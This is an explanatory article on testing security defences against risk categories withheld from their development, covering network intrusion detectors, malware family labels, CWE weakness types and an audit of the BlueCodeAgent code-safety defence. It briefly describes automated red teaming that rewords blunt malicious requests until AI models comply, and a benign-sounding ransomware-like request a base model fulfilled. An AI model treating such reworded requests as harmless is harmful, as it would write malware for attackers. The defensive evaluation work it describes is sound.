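# Testing security defences on risk categories withheld from their development

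## What a held-out category test measures

A security defence labels items, such as programs, pieces of source code, network connections or requests typed to an AI model, as safe or unsafe. It may be a trained classifier, a language model working from a written prompt, or a set of hand-written rules. People build all three kinds from examples of known risks. The usual test withholds some of those examples and counts how many the finished defence labels correctly. A held-out category test withholds a whole category of risk, such as one family of malware, during development and then measures the defence's performance on that category.

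The two tests can give very different results. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained four detectors to tell attacks from ordinary traffic in CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of recorded network connections. The attacks came from six families, including port scans (probing a machine for open services), password guessing, and floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a server. Zaro set each detector's threshold to wrongly flag about 1% of ordinary connections. For the first test, Zaro split the connections randomly between training and testing. For the second, Zaro retrained each detector six times, leaving out a different family each time, and tested it on the missing family.

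| Detector | Attacks caught, random split | Attacks caught, family withheld (mean of six) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 40.2% |
| 1D-CNN | 99.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9% | 22.8% |

The random forest and XGBoost both combine many decision trees, and they perform equally well on the random split. But the random forest catches almost twice as much as XGBoost when the tested family is missing from training. The two neural networks in the lower rows do even worse than XGBoost on that test.

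Detection rates varied widely around these averages. Every detector caught all the distributed floods (DDoS) it had never trained on, plausibly because the training data still included the closely related single-source floods (DoS). XGBoost caught only 10% of unseen port scans, and the neural networks caught at most 7%. The random forest caught between 81% and 85% of them in two of Zaro's five runs and between 23% and 26% in the other three, though the runs differed only in the random draw of data and the model's random starting point.

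### Why a random split flatters the defence

Part of the explanation is that one attack session produces many connections with almost identical statistics, and a random split scatters them across training and testing. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares a random split with one that places each recording entirely in training or entirely in testing. With one set of input features, the random split raised the share of attacks caught from 79.7% to 93.7%. The size of the effect varied across the four feature sets, and one showed no effect.

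Code and malware datasets have the same problem. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026) points out that training and test examples in vulnerability datasets share projects, time periods and recurring ways of fixing a bug. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) notes that one variant of a malicious program may circulate as several files that do substantially the same thing but have different hashes (short fingerprints used to recognise identical files). Removing exact duplicates therefore leaves many functional duplicates.

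Near-copies probably explain only the smaller part of the drop in Zaro's data. Zaro repeated the experiment with three of the detectors, training on the earliest 70% of each family and testing on the latest 30%, which should reduce the overlap from shared sessions. The detectors still caught between 96.2% and 99.8% of attacks from families they had trained on. On withheld families they averaged 69.6%, 37.2% and 18.2%, a little below their scores in the original experiment. Zaro did not run a split that keeps every session whole, so some overlap may remain. Still, the large drop appears when a family is removed from training, which is the change a held-out category test isolates.

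Modified versions of known attacks can't replace withheld families in these tests either. Zaro had planned to use modified attacks as a stand-in for new ones and added withheld families only as a sanity check. The stand-in failed that check, as the detectors still caught 90.9% to 99.7% of the modified attacks, even with the strongest changes a realistic budget allowed. A modified port scan still resembles the port scans in the training data, while a new family may resemble nothing in it.

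### Training, validation and test data

Developers normally divide their examples into training, validation and test data. They fit the defence to the training data, use the validation data for choices such as where to set the threshold, and keep the test data for the final measurement. Zaro, for example, set each threshold so that 99% of a validation set of ordinary connections scored below it.

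Cross-validation makes fuller use of limited data. The tester divides the examples into several portions, or folds, and repeats the experiment, testing on each fold once and training on the others. The tester usually assigns examples to folds at random, but in a leave-one-category-out test each fold is one category. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both designs on the same detectors and the same 4,047 recorded sessions of AI agents at work. The first design used random folds with a similar mix of sessions in each, and the second used seven folds that each withheld one family of attacks.

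A category is seen for a defence if it contributed to that defence's development, and unseen otherwise. The same category can therefore be seen for one defence and unseen for another. For example, port scans are unseen for one of Zaro's six retrained random forests and seen for the other five.

### Three kinds of category

For vulnerable code, the categories are usually types from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software weaknesses that the non-profit MITRE maintains. Its *CWE-89* entry covers SQL injection, in which a program builds a database command from a user's text without neutralising special characters, so the user can insert their own commands. To withhold CWE-89, a tester removes every example of SQL injection from development and then checks whether the defence can tell code with that flaw from safe code.

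For malware, the category is the family, which *MOTIF* (2021) defines as a collection of malicious files derived from common source code. Raff and Nicholas report that Conficker, a family prevalent in 2008 and 2009, went through five major revisions. A random split would probably put several of those revisions in training and others in testing. In *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*, Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023) never put the same family in both training and testing, and they call generalisation to new families "the ultimate goal of any malware detector".

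Bias groups are the third kind, and they matter for defences that screen what people ask an AI to write. *BlueCodeAgent* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2025), which presents a defence for AI code generators, gives the example of a request for software that ranks job candidates by ethnicity. A tester could develop the defence on requests for software that discriminates by age or religion, then test it on this request.

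### Reading the scores

Suppose a defence checks 1,000 programs, of which 100 are unsafe, with these results:

| | Flagged as unsafe | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of unsafe items that the defence flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Researchers who study network attacks usually call it the detection rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71. The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that the defence flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%.

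Accuracy, the share of all items labelled correctly, is 93.5%, but a defence that passed everything would score 90%. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns against accuracy for this reason. It also describes the base-rate fallacy, which it credits to the researcher Axelsson. Unsafe items are rare in real use. If the same defence, with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, checked 100,000 programs of which only 100 were unsafe, it would raise 80 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, and its precision would fall from 64% to under 2%. Precision and F1 depend on the mix of items in the test, so scores from two categories of different sizes may not be comparable even when the defence handles both equally well.

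AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, cannot be calculated from the table alone. Most defences give each item a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. The table shows the results at one threshold, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Other thresholds give other pairs of values, which together trace a curve, and AUROC is the area beneath it. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. If two unsafe items score 0.9 and 0.6 and three safe ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the unsafe item scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is about 0.83.

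AUROC averages over every threshold, including ones nobody would use, so it can be high even when the defence is failing. Zaro's XGBoost detector had an AUROC of 0.949 on withheld port scans but caught only 10% of them. The missed scans scored higher than most ordinary traffic but fell below the threshold, which was set at the highest-scoring 1% of that traffic.

F1 can mislead even more. Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, withheld two attack families and tested their detectors on 159 attacks from those families among 182,177 ordinary connections. None of the detectors caught any of the attacks. The best one still had an F1 above 0.998, because the team averaged the F1 scores for ordinary connections and attacks in proportion to the size of each class, and attacks made up less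 than a thousandth of the total. So the first figure to look for is recall on the withheld category at a stated false-positive rate.

### A toy example

A dataset might contain 400 vulnerable pieces of code, 100 from each of four weakness types, and 400 safe ones. The types are SQL injection; command injection, which is the same mistake made with operating-system commands; out-of-bounds write, where a program writes outside the memory set aside for it; and use after free, where a program keeps using memory it has released. A random split puts 80 examples of each type in training and 20 in testing, and divides the safe code in the same proportion.

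Say the detector catches 18 out of 20 examples of any type it has trained on. Now the tester retrains it four times, each time removing one type from the training data, and scores it on the same 20 test examples of that type. These numbers are invented:

| Weakness type | Caught, random split | Caught, type withheld |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 18 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Command injection | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
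| Out-of-bounds write | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Use after free | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| All four | 72 of 80 (90%) | 30 of 80 (37.5%) |

Assume too that the detector wrongly flags 4 of the 80 safe test examples every time, a false-positive rate of 5%. The test items and training method are the same in both columns. Both percentages are correct, but the 90% is a fair forecast for more code with these four weaknesses, while the 37.5% is a forecast for a fifth weakness that the detector was not trained on.

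The second forecast is much less reliable, because it assumes that the fifth type will resemble the first four about as much as they resemble each other. Here, training on either of the two injection flaws helps a detector find the other. For example, a detector that has learned to treat user text in a system command as unsafe has learned most of what it needs to detect SQL injection. If the fifth type is another kind of injection, 60% is a better guess than 37.5%, but if it is unrelated to the first four, 5% may be closer.

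### Unsafe, or merely new

Flagging an unsafe item from a new category is a different task from noticing that the category is new. The second task belongs to open-set recognition, which Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) describe in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* as sorting items from classes the classifier has seen while also dealing with items from classes it has not. Similarly, Raff and Nicholas propose that software for sorting malware into families should have an extra class for files that are "not in existing families". An analyst tracing where a file came from needs to know whether its family is new, but a defence that only has to block the file does not. If the defence mistakes a new worm for Conficker, it still blocks the worm and receives full credit in a held-out category test.

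Zaro tested whether novelty could serve as a warning sign of danger, using two detectors trained only on ordinary traffic, which flag whatever looks unusual. At the 1% false-positive setting they caught only 10.5% and 4.6% of attacks, averaged over the six families, largely because ordinary traffic contains many odd but harmless connections. Zaro also retrained the tree-based detectors to recognise each known family by name and to flag anything they could not confidently call ordinary. XGBoost's recall on withheld families rose from 40.2% to 52.7%, but the random forest's fell from 76.2% to 67.0%.

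Ievtushenko and colleagues found a similar mismatch in code. They measured how far each test example was from the training data and how often a model could tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version, where guessing would be right half the time. Code from vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 was farthest from the training data, yet the model was right on 57.4% of it. The model was right on only 51.7% of code from unfamiliar projects, which was closer to the training data.

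### Withholding something other than a category

Testers can also withhold a time period, training on older items and testing on newer ones. The newer items include new versions of old categories as well as new categories, so the score combines performance on both. Withholding a software project, as Ievtushenko and colleagues did with the code of krb5 and postgres, tests a defence on unfamiliar code that may contain familiar weaknesses. Withholding a dataset, as *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does for classifiers of malicious prompts, changes the source of the examples and often how people wrote and labelled them, but the kinds of attack may stay the same.

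*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* advises choosing the split based on what the deployer needs to know. A company that retrains its malware detector every month mostly wants to know how it will perform on next month's files, and a time split comes closest to measuring that. To learn how the detector would handle a malware family missing from its collection, the company has to withhold a family from training and test the detector on it.

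## A complete example: BlueCodeAgent and its three withheld risk types

BlueCodeAgent screens users' requests to an AI code generator and checks code for vulnerabilities. It uses an existing language model, the base model, whose weights stay fixed. It adds a store of risky and safe examples, called the knowledge base, and a procedure for consulting it. To withhold a category, Guo and colleagues only had to leave its examples out of the knowledge base, whereas Zaro had to retrain every detector for each missing family.

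The BlueCodeAgent paper has two versions. The 2025 version covers biased requests, malicious requests and vulnerable code. The 2026 version, published at the machine learning conference ICML, adds prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions that divert the model from its task. Some results differ between the two.

### How the defence reaches a verdict

The examples come from red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Guo and colleagues automated it with language models. For bias, they combined a list of social groups with a list of situations and had an uncensored model write discriminatory requests. For malicious requests, an automated agent reworked blunt requests until the target models often complied. For vulnerable code, GPT-4o wrote pairs of snippets, one with a given weakness and one without.

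BlueCodeAgent converts each new item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the three stored examples with the most similar embeddings. GPT-4o summarises those three examples into a short set of rules, which the paper calls a constitution. The base model then reads the rules together with the item and gives its verdict.

One published example is a request for a Python program that encodes a file and displays a password prompt. Ransomware does something similar, but nothing in the request sounds malicious. The base model wrote the program, and did so again when given a reminder to refuse several named kinds of malware, including ransomware. It refused when given GPT-4o's rules for this request, which included a warning about code that both encodes data and adds password protection.

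For code, BlueCodeAgent adds a testing step if the base model reports a vulnerability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes tests meant to trigger the reported flaw, and BlueCodeAgent runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment. It then makes a final judgement from the code, the rules, the first analysis and the test results. If the base model finds no vulnerability, the verdict is "safe" and BlueCodeAgent runs no tests. The tests can therefore help clear code that the base model wrongly flagged, but they can't catch a vulnerability that it missed.

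### The withheld categories

Guo and colleagues based the malicious requests on two existing benchmarks. The first, *RedCode* (2024), includes RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 prompts, with 20 for each of eight categories of malware. Each prompt describes a Python function for the model to write. The second, *RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024), has 473 prompts covering 11 types of malicious code. The 11 language models tested on it refused 60.8% of plain-text requests containing words such as "virus" or "attack", but only 28.4% of those that described what the code should do without using such words. A defence therefore has plenty of room to improve on a base model working alone.

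The weakness types come from a third benchmark, *SecCodePLT* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2024). Experts wrote 153 programming tasks covering 27 CWE types, with a vulnerable and a repaired solution for each task. A language model then varied the tasks and the code, producing 1,345 samples.

This is how the 2025 version divides the categories:

| Risk | In the knowledge base | In the test |
|---|---|---|
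| Biased requests | Age, disability status, education, gender identity, hours per week, income, marital status, nationality | Occupation, physical appearance, race, relationship, religion, sex, sexual orientation, socio-economic status, workclass |
| Malicious requests (RedCode-Gen) | Adware, rootkit, trojans, virus | DDoS, ransomware, spyware, virus, others |
| Malicious requests (RMCBench) | Spyware, trojan horses, viruses, worms | Adware, network attacks, phishing, ransomware, rootkits, vulnerability exploitation, others |
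| Vulnerable code | CWE-22, 74, 77, 78, 79, 94, 95, 120, 200, 281, 295, 327, 338 | CWE-347, 352, 367, 400, 502, 601, 611, 732, 770, 862, 863, 915, 918, 1333 |

The bias row has 8 groups for development and 9 for testing. The last row has 13 CWE types for development and 14 for testing. Viruses appear on both sides of the RedCode-Gen row, so that part of the test isn't fully held out. For biased and malicious requests, the safe test items are ordinary programming exercises from MBPP, a public collection. For vulnerable code, the safe items are repaired versions of the vulnerable snippets. This makes the task much harder, because a snippet and its repaired version may differ by only a line or two.

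A worked example in the paper raises a question about the last row. Its code displays a user's profile only to that user or to an administrator, and the correct label is "safe". The base model flagged the code for missing authorisation, with or without GPT-4o's rules, and the sandbox tests then cleared it. The rules for this item deal directly with authorisation, and one is that users who aren't administrators should see only their own data. But missing authorisation is CWE-862, a withheld type. The rules may have come from a related development type, such as CWE-200 (exposing sensitive information), or the example may come from a run in which CWE-862 was available. The three retrieved items would show which explanation is right, but the worked example leaves them out.

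### Results on unseen requests

For biased and malicious requests, the 2025 version compares BlueCodeAgent with four alternatives. Three are ways of prompting the base model: asking it directly, adding a general reminder about safety, and adding a reminder that lists specific risks. The fourth is PurpCode, a model trained to reason about code safety. BlueCodeAgent's F1 was 29% higher than the best alternative's on biased requests, 11% higher on RedCode-Gen requests and 9% higher on RMCBench requests. Guo and colleagues describe its scores on these tasks as approaching 1.0.

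The detailed reminder is a demanding comparison because, for malicious requests, it told the base model to look for ransomware and DDoS attacks, both withheld categories. BlueCodeAgent had no stored examples of either but still did better. This suggests that a few concrete rules drawn from other risks can help a model more than being told which risk to look for.

The headline averages combine these tasks with vulnerable code, where the results are much weaker. Guo and colleagues report an average F1 improvement of 12.7% over four datasets in the 2025 version and 14.7% over four tasks in the ICML version. The ICML figure uses GPT-4o as the base model and direct prompting as the comparison.

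### Flagging everything

The 2025 version tests vulnerable code on 140 vulnerable snippets, an average of ten for each withheld CWE type, and 140 safe ones. It gives the number of correct and incorrect verdicts for each method, from which anyone can recompute F1 and accuracy:

| Method | Vulnerable snippets flagged | Safe snippets flagged | Correct, of 280 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 140 | 140 | 140 (50.0%) | 0.667 |
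| GPT-4o alone | 121 | 116 | 145 (51.8%) | 0.642 |
| GPT-4o + sandbox | 112 | 97 | 155 (55.4%) | 0.642 |
| GPT-4o + retrieved examples | 130 | 129 | 141 (50.4%) | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o + rules | 129 | 120 | 149 (53.2%) | 0.663 |
| GPT-4o + rules + sandbox | 128 | 109 | 159 (56.8%) | 0.679 |
| Claude alone | 116 | 54 | 202 (72.1%) | 0.748 |
| Claude + sandbox | 111 | 42 | 209 (74.6%) | 0.758 |
| Claude + retrieved examples | 117 | 44 | 213 (76.1%) | 0.777 |
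| Claude + rules | 123 | 62 | 201 (71.8%) | 0.757 |
| Claude + rules + sandbox | 119 | 50 | 209 (74.6%) | 0.770 |

The first row, which isn't in the paper, shows a defence that calls every snippet vulnerable. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 50%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.667. GPT-4o scores lower than this, with 0.64 alone and 0.66 with the rules added. The full system reaches 0.68. PurpCode's published score on the same task is 0.67, which to two decimal places equals the score for flagging everything.

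F1 rewards indiscriminate flagging because it ignores safe items that a defence correctly passes. A useful way to write it is

F1 = 2 × (unsafe items flagged) / (all items flagged + all unsafe items).

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) use this form in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* to prove that a classifier with no information gets its highest expected F1 by flagging everything. A defence that flags c of these 280 snippets at random will catch c/2 vulnerable ones on average, so its expected F1 is c / (c + 140). This is 0.50 if it flags half the snippets and rises steadily to 0.667 if it flags them all.

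The same formula helps to separate real improvement from extra flagging. GPT-4o alone flagged 237 snippets and caught 121 vulnerable ones, while random flagging at that rate would catch 118.5 on average. The full system also flagged 237 snippets, but 128 of them were vulnerable. The rise from 0.64 to 0.68 therefore reflects better detection, since the system flagged seven more vulnerable snippets and seven fewer safe ones. But it still flags 78% of safe code, which would make it useless to most developers, and seven snippets may be too few to rule out chance.

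*Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) ran into the same problem. Flagging everything in its balanced data also earns an F1 of 0.67, so it uses accuracy as its main measure. On each of three collections of C and C++ functions, GPT-4.1's accuracy was between 51% and 52%. Its F1 scores were between 0.61 and 0.63, which could look like moderate success if reported alone.

The Claude results are much better, but mostly because of the base model. Claude alone scores 0.75 and labels 72% of the snippets correctly, and the full BlueCodeAgent system adds only seven correct verdicts.

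### How much the other categories helped

Only part of BlueCodeAgent depends on knowledge of other categories. The rules and the retrieved examples come from the 13 development types, but the sandbox would work just as well with an empty knowledge base. Measuring how much the development types helped therefore requires comparing the rows with rules to the corresponding rows without them.

Adding the rules barely changed the number of correct verdicts. For GPT-4o, it rose from 145 to 149 without the sandbox and from 155 to 159 with it. For Claude, it fell from 202 to 201 without the sandbox and stayed at 209 with it. F1 rose in all four comparisons because the rules made both models flag more code, as Guo and colleagues observe. On this evidence, rules about 13 weakness types did little to help either model tell vulnerable code from safe code in the other 14.

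Claude did benefit from seeing the three retrieved examples without a summary. It gave 213 correct verdicts, 11 more than when it worked alone and more than with any other method in the table. GPT-4o, given examples in the same way, got 141 right, one more than it would have by flagging everything. So something in the development types may carry over to new ones, but a weaker model can't use it and the summary may lose some of it.

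The ICML version of BlueCodeAgent reports that dynamic testing, its term for the sandbox step, cut false positives by 19.3% on average compared with the base model. That figure matches the results for the sandbox without the rules, where false positives fell from 116 to 97 for GPT-4o and from 54 to 42 for Claude. In the full system they fell only to 109 and 50, an average cut of about 7%.

### Gains with seen and unseen knowledge

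Guo and colleagues also ran the test with seen categories. They divided each category's test cases into two parts, used one as the knowledge base and tested on the other. In both conditions they report the gain, which is BlueCodeAgent's F1 minus that of the base model alone.

| Task | Seen, 2025 | Unseen, 2025 | Seen, ICML 2026 | Unseen, ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased requests | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
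| Malicious requests (RedCode-Gen) | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Malicious requests (RMCBench) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Prompt injection | not tested | not tested | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Vulnerable code | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Seen knowledge helped more than unseen knowledge in every row. For requests, unseen knowledge provided between about two thirds (RMCBench) and about nine tenths (prompt injection) of the gain from seen knowledge. For vulnerable code, it provided four fifths of that gain in the 2025 version but less than half in the ICML version. The seen and unseen scores for code in the 2025 version differ by only 0.01, which is too little to interpret without knowing how much such scores vary by chance.

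The changes between versions are a reason not to read much into small differences in the table. The gain from unseen knowledge on RMCBench requests went from 0.10 to 0.23. That change is larger than the difference between seen and unseen knowledge in either version, so whatever changed in the experiment affected the gain more than whether the category was available.

Subtracting the base model's score leaves the gain that BlueCodeAgent adds. GPT-4o was almost certainly trained on text about ransomware, racial discrimination and missing authorisation, so none of the withheld categories is new to it, and its score when working alone already includes the benefit of that training. For the same reason, the gain doesn't measure how the system would handle a risk that the base model has never encountered.

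It also makes the seen-unseen gap harder to recover. The difference between two gains equals the difference between two F1 scores only if the base model scores the same in both conditions. Suppose BlueCodeAgent scores 0.90 with seen knowledge and 0.85 with unseen knowledge, but the seen test has easier items, so the base model scores 0.65 on the seen test and 0.60 on the unseen test. Both gains are then 0.25, and the 0.05 gap between BlueCodeAgent's scores disappears. The seen condition used only part of the test cases, so the two tests could have differed in difficulty like this if the unseen condition used all of them.

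The size of the knowledge base may differ too, since seen knowledge came from part of the test cases and unseen knowledge came from a separate collection. A larger knowledge base is more likely to contain three close matches for any item, whatever its category, so a difference in size could widen or narrow the gap. Storing the same number of examples in each condition and scoring the same test items would avoid both problems.

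Scores close to 1.0 also make gains hard to compare. If the base model already scores 0.80 on a task, no knowledge base can raise the score by more than 0.20. Two knowledge bases of different quality could then produce similar gains, and a small gap between them would be weak evidence of how well the defence copes with new categories.

Part of the gain may also come from the helper models. GPT-4o writes the rules even when the base model is weaker, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes the sandbox tests even when the base model is GPT-4o. A weak base model could improve because of GPT-4o's knowledge of bias, regardless of which examples BlueCodeAgent retrieved. This affects the comparison between seen and unseen knowledge less, because both conditions use the same helpers. A useful control for the gains would be to have GPT-4o write rules from three unrelated examples, or from none, and measure how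 much of the improvement remains.

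## Deciding when two categories are really different

How strict a held-out category test is depends on how the categories are defined. If two categories cover nearly the same thing, withholding only one leaves very similar examples in training. Zaro's network detectors caught every distributed flood without training on that family, but they had trained on single-source floods. If the dataset had put both kinds under one name, withholding that category could have produced a much lower score with the same traffic and detectors.

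### The levels of the CWE

MITRE describes software weaknesses at four levels of detail. In this table, each example is a child of the one above it:

| Level | What an entry describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | A broad theme | CWE-664, improper control of a resource through its lifetime |
| Class | A weakness in abstract terms, usually for any language or technology | CWE-913, improper control of dynamically managed code resources |
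| Base | A weakness with enough detail to suggest ways of detecting and preventing it | CWE-94, code injection |
| Variant | A weakness tied to a type of product, often one language or technology | CWE-95, eval injection |

Code injection (CWE-94) happens when a program builds code out of text that an outsider can influence. Eval injection (CWE-95) is the special case where the program passes that text to a function that runs it immediately. A tester could withhold CWE-95, keep CWE-94, and still have eval injection in the development data. One example in MITRE's *CWE-94* entry is a short Python script that passes a user's input straight to `eval`.

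Imprecise labels make it harder to keep a category withheld. MITRE's CWE-668 entry covers the exposure of a resource to the wrong people or programs, and MITRE warns that the label "is often misused as a catch-all". A code snippet with a class-level label like this one may therefore belong to a more specific type that the tester meant to withhold.

Siblings, which share a parent, are harder to judge. MITRE's *CWE-913* is the parent of both CWE-94 and CWE-502. In CWE-502, a program rebuilds objects from data that an attacker may have altered. In both siblings, outside input controls what the program runs. A detector that can follow outside input to a call to `eval` may only need to learn the names of a few other dangerous functions to catch CWE-502.

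But two siblings can look quite different in code, and distant types can look alike. MITRE's *CWE VIEW* page for the research hierarchy explains that it is organised mainly by abstract behaviour, rather than by how people detect weaknesses or where they appear in code. The hierarchy isn't fully consistent either. A maintenance note in MITRE's *CWE-664* entry mentions "perspective/layering issues", because some of the entry's children correspond to stages in a resource's life and others, such as CWE-400 (uncontrolled resource consumption), do not. A shared parent is a good reason to look more closely at two types, but it doesn't measure how much a detector can carry over from one to the other.

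An entry can also have several parents. CWE-94 sits under both CWE-913 and CWE-74, the class for injection. MITRE also publishes a simpler, two-level arrangement for labelling reported vulnerabilities, where CWE-94 appears only under CWE-74. So CWE-94 and CWE-502 are siblings in the more detailed arrangement but not in the simpler one.

### Malware family names

Researchers rarely have the source code that would show which malicious files belong to the same family. *MOTIF* cites an average of about ten hours for an expert to fully analyse an unfamiliar file. Most large datasets therefore take their family names from antivirus products. AVClass, a free tool that automates this, supplied the labels for the 485,000 malicious files in the EMBER2018 dataset.

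AVClass starts with a scan report, which lists the names that many antivirus products give a file. It splits those names into parts, discards generic parts such as "trojan", merges the aliases it knows, and picks the family name with the most votes. Suppose two products call a file AgentTesla, two call it Agensla and one calls it "generic malware". AVClass should discard the last name. If its alias list includes Agensla as another name for AgentTesla, the family gets four votes. If not, the two names tie, and files from one family can end up under two labels.

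The MOTIF dataset can be used to check malware family labels derived from antivirus products, because its 3,095 Windows files come with family names from experts' published analyses. The labelling tool AVClass named the correct family for only 46.8% of them. A majority vote among the antivirus products was correct for 1,178 files and wrong for 719, and the other 1,198 had no majority. For 577 files, none of the products gave the correct name, so no method of counting votes could have found it.

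Wrong names do less damage to a held-out category test than these figures suggest. If AVClass gave every WannaCry file the same wrong name, withholding that name would still withhold WannaCry. The problem arises when files from one family carry different labels. This lowers clustering recall, which is usually defined as the share of all files that carry the most common label in their true family. AVClass scored 67.4% on MOTIF, so roughly a third of the files had a different label or none. A tester who withheld only the most common label could leave many of those files in training.

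Better alias lists help a little. The 454 families in MOTIF have 968 aliases in total, and WannaCry alone has 15. Giving AVClass the full list raised its clustering recall to 70.0%. Many of the remaining errors occurred because antivirus products had named a variant of the correct family or another family with similar abilities.

It is also unclear when a new version of a program becomes a new family. *MOTIF* treats two names as separate families if the malware gained significant new functions and later reports used the new name. If the criminals only changed the name, as when Babax became Osno, it treats the names as aliases. This is a reasonable rule for tracking malware, but a variant with new functions may still share most of its code with the original. For one evaluation of AVClass, researchers merged six variants of DroidKungFu, an Android family, into one. In a leave-one-category-out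 test, keeping the six apart would give six rounds, each with five close relatives of the withheld variant in the training data, while merging them would give one round with none of them in the training data.

Some malware labels don't describe a family. One of the nine "families" in the dataset from a 2015 Kaggle malware competition is Obfuscator.ACY, Microsoft Defender's label for malware whose code has been disguised. Withholding it would withhold a kind of disguise, and the disguised programs might belong to any family. One name can also cover unrelated things. "Snake" refers to both the ransomware Ekans and the hacking group Turla.

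MOTIF has 131 families with only one file each, and a detector's recall on each of these can only be 0% or 100%. A tester can withhold them all together and report one score for the set, but should first check whether any is an unrecognised alias of a larger family. Discarding files with disputed names is risky, because keeping only files with a majority label would remove 39% of MOTIF, and the files that antivirus products agree on are probably the easiest to detect.

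### Bias groups

Bias groups have no shared source code and no central catalogue like the CWE. Datasets use different labels, so a tester has to normalise the labels before combining datasets.

Spelling differences between labels are the easiest to remove. *MOTIF* normalises malware names by converting them to lower case and removing everything except letters and digits. The same step would merge "Socio-economic status" with "socioeconomic status", but connecting "sex" with "gender" requires a hand-made table that maps every label to a standard term.

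The tester also has to choose whether to withhold a whole attribute, such as religion, or only a group within it, such as Muslims. A defence developed on requests that discriminate against Christians faces a much easier test on requests that discriminate against Muslims than it would if religion had been withheld altogether. Both tests can be useful, but "unseen bias group" could describe either.

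Overlap between attributes is the hardest part, because a table of synonyms won't reveal it. Income, for example, is one of the main things people use to judge socio-economic status, though the two terms are not synonyms. The safest approach is to put such attributes on the same side of the split. BlueCodeAgent's example of software that ranks job candidates by ethnicity could be labelled as race, which is withheld, or as nationality, which is in the knowledge base, so the choice of label determines whether the request counts as seen or unseen.

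### Auditing BlueCodeAgent's lists

Applying these checks to BlueCodeAgent's published categories turns up close relatives on opposite sides of the split for all three kinds of risk:

| Withheld category | Related category in the knowledge base | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Virus (RedCode-Gen) | Virus | Same category |
| CWE-732, incorrect permissions for a critical resource | CWE-281, failure to preserve permissions | Parent and child |
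| CWE-732 | CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information | Shared parent, CWE-668 |
| CWE-502, deserialisation of untrusted data | CWE-94, code injection | Shared parent, CWE-913 |
| CWE-915, uncontrolled changes to an object's attributes | CWE-94, code injection | Shared parent, CWE-913 |
| Sex | Gender identity | Overlapping attributes |
| Socio-economic status | Income | One is part of the other |
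| Relationship | Marital status | Overlapping attributes |

CWE-281 and CWE-732 are the most closely linked of the weakness types. MITRE's *CWE-281* entry describes software that fails to preserve permissions correctly when copying, restoring or sharing something, and lists CWE-732 as its parent. MITRE's *CWE-732* entry gives the example of a file-copying library function that can leave the copy with the wrong permissions. A snippet based on that example could carry either label.

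These links affect at least three of the 14 withheld weakness types, or about 30 of the 140 vulnerable snippets, assuming the average of 10 per type. Such overlap should make a test easier, but adding rules from the knowledge base barely changed the number of correct verdicts. A stricter split would probably make the result for code look even worse.

The overlap matters more for biased requests, where BlueCodeAgent's gain from unseen knowledge was much larger, at 0.20 in the 2025 version. Three of the nine withheld groups have a close counterpart in the knowledge base, and others may not be new either. Race overlaps with nationality, and both occupation and workclass (the type of employer or employment) are connected to income, education and hours worked. Physical appearance, religion and sexual orientation seem the most likely to be new. A gain close to 0.20 on those three would make the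 claim that BlueCodeAgent copes with unseen bias much more convincing.

Some of the withheld groups also overlap with each other. Guo and colleagues illustrate workclass with a request to score people by type of job, which would fit occupation just as well. This overlap means that the nine groups provide fewer than nine independent tests, though it doesn't leak anything from the knowledge base.

For malicious requests, the simplest correction is to leave viruses out of the RedCode-Gen score. Adware and rootkits are in the knowledge base for RedCode-Gen but withheld for RMCBench, while spyware is included for RMCBench but withheld for RedCode-Gen. If BlueCodeAgent searches the examples for both benchmarks at once, it has examples of all three categories, so none of them was really withheld. Guo and colleagues list the two sets of examples separately, but they also describe equipping BlueCodeAgent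 with the knowledge base as a whole, so the searches may not have been separate.

Malware types can overlap even when their names are on the correct sides. "Worm" describes how a program spreads, while "ransomware" describes what it does to the victim. For RMCBench, worms are in the knowledge base and ransomware is withheld, so a request for a program like WannaCry, which was both, could belong on either side. Both benchmarks also withhold a category called "others", and readers can't tell from the name whether its contents resemble anything in the knowledge base.

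### Withholding related categories together

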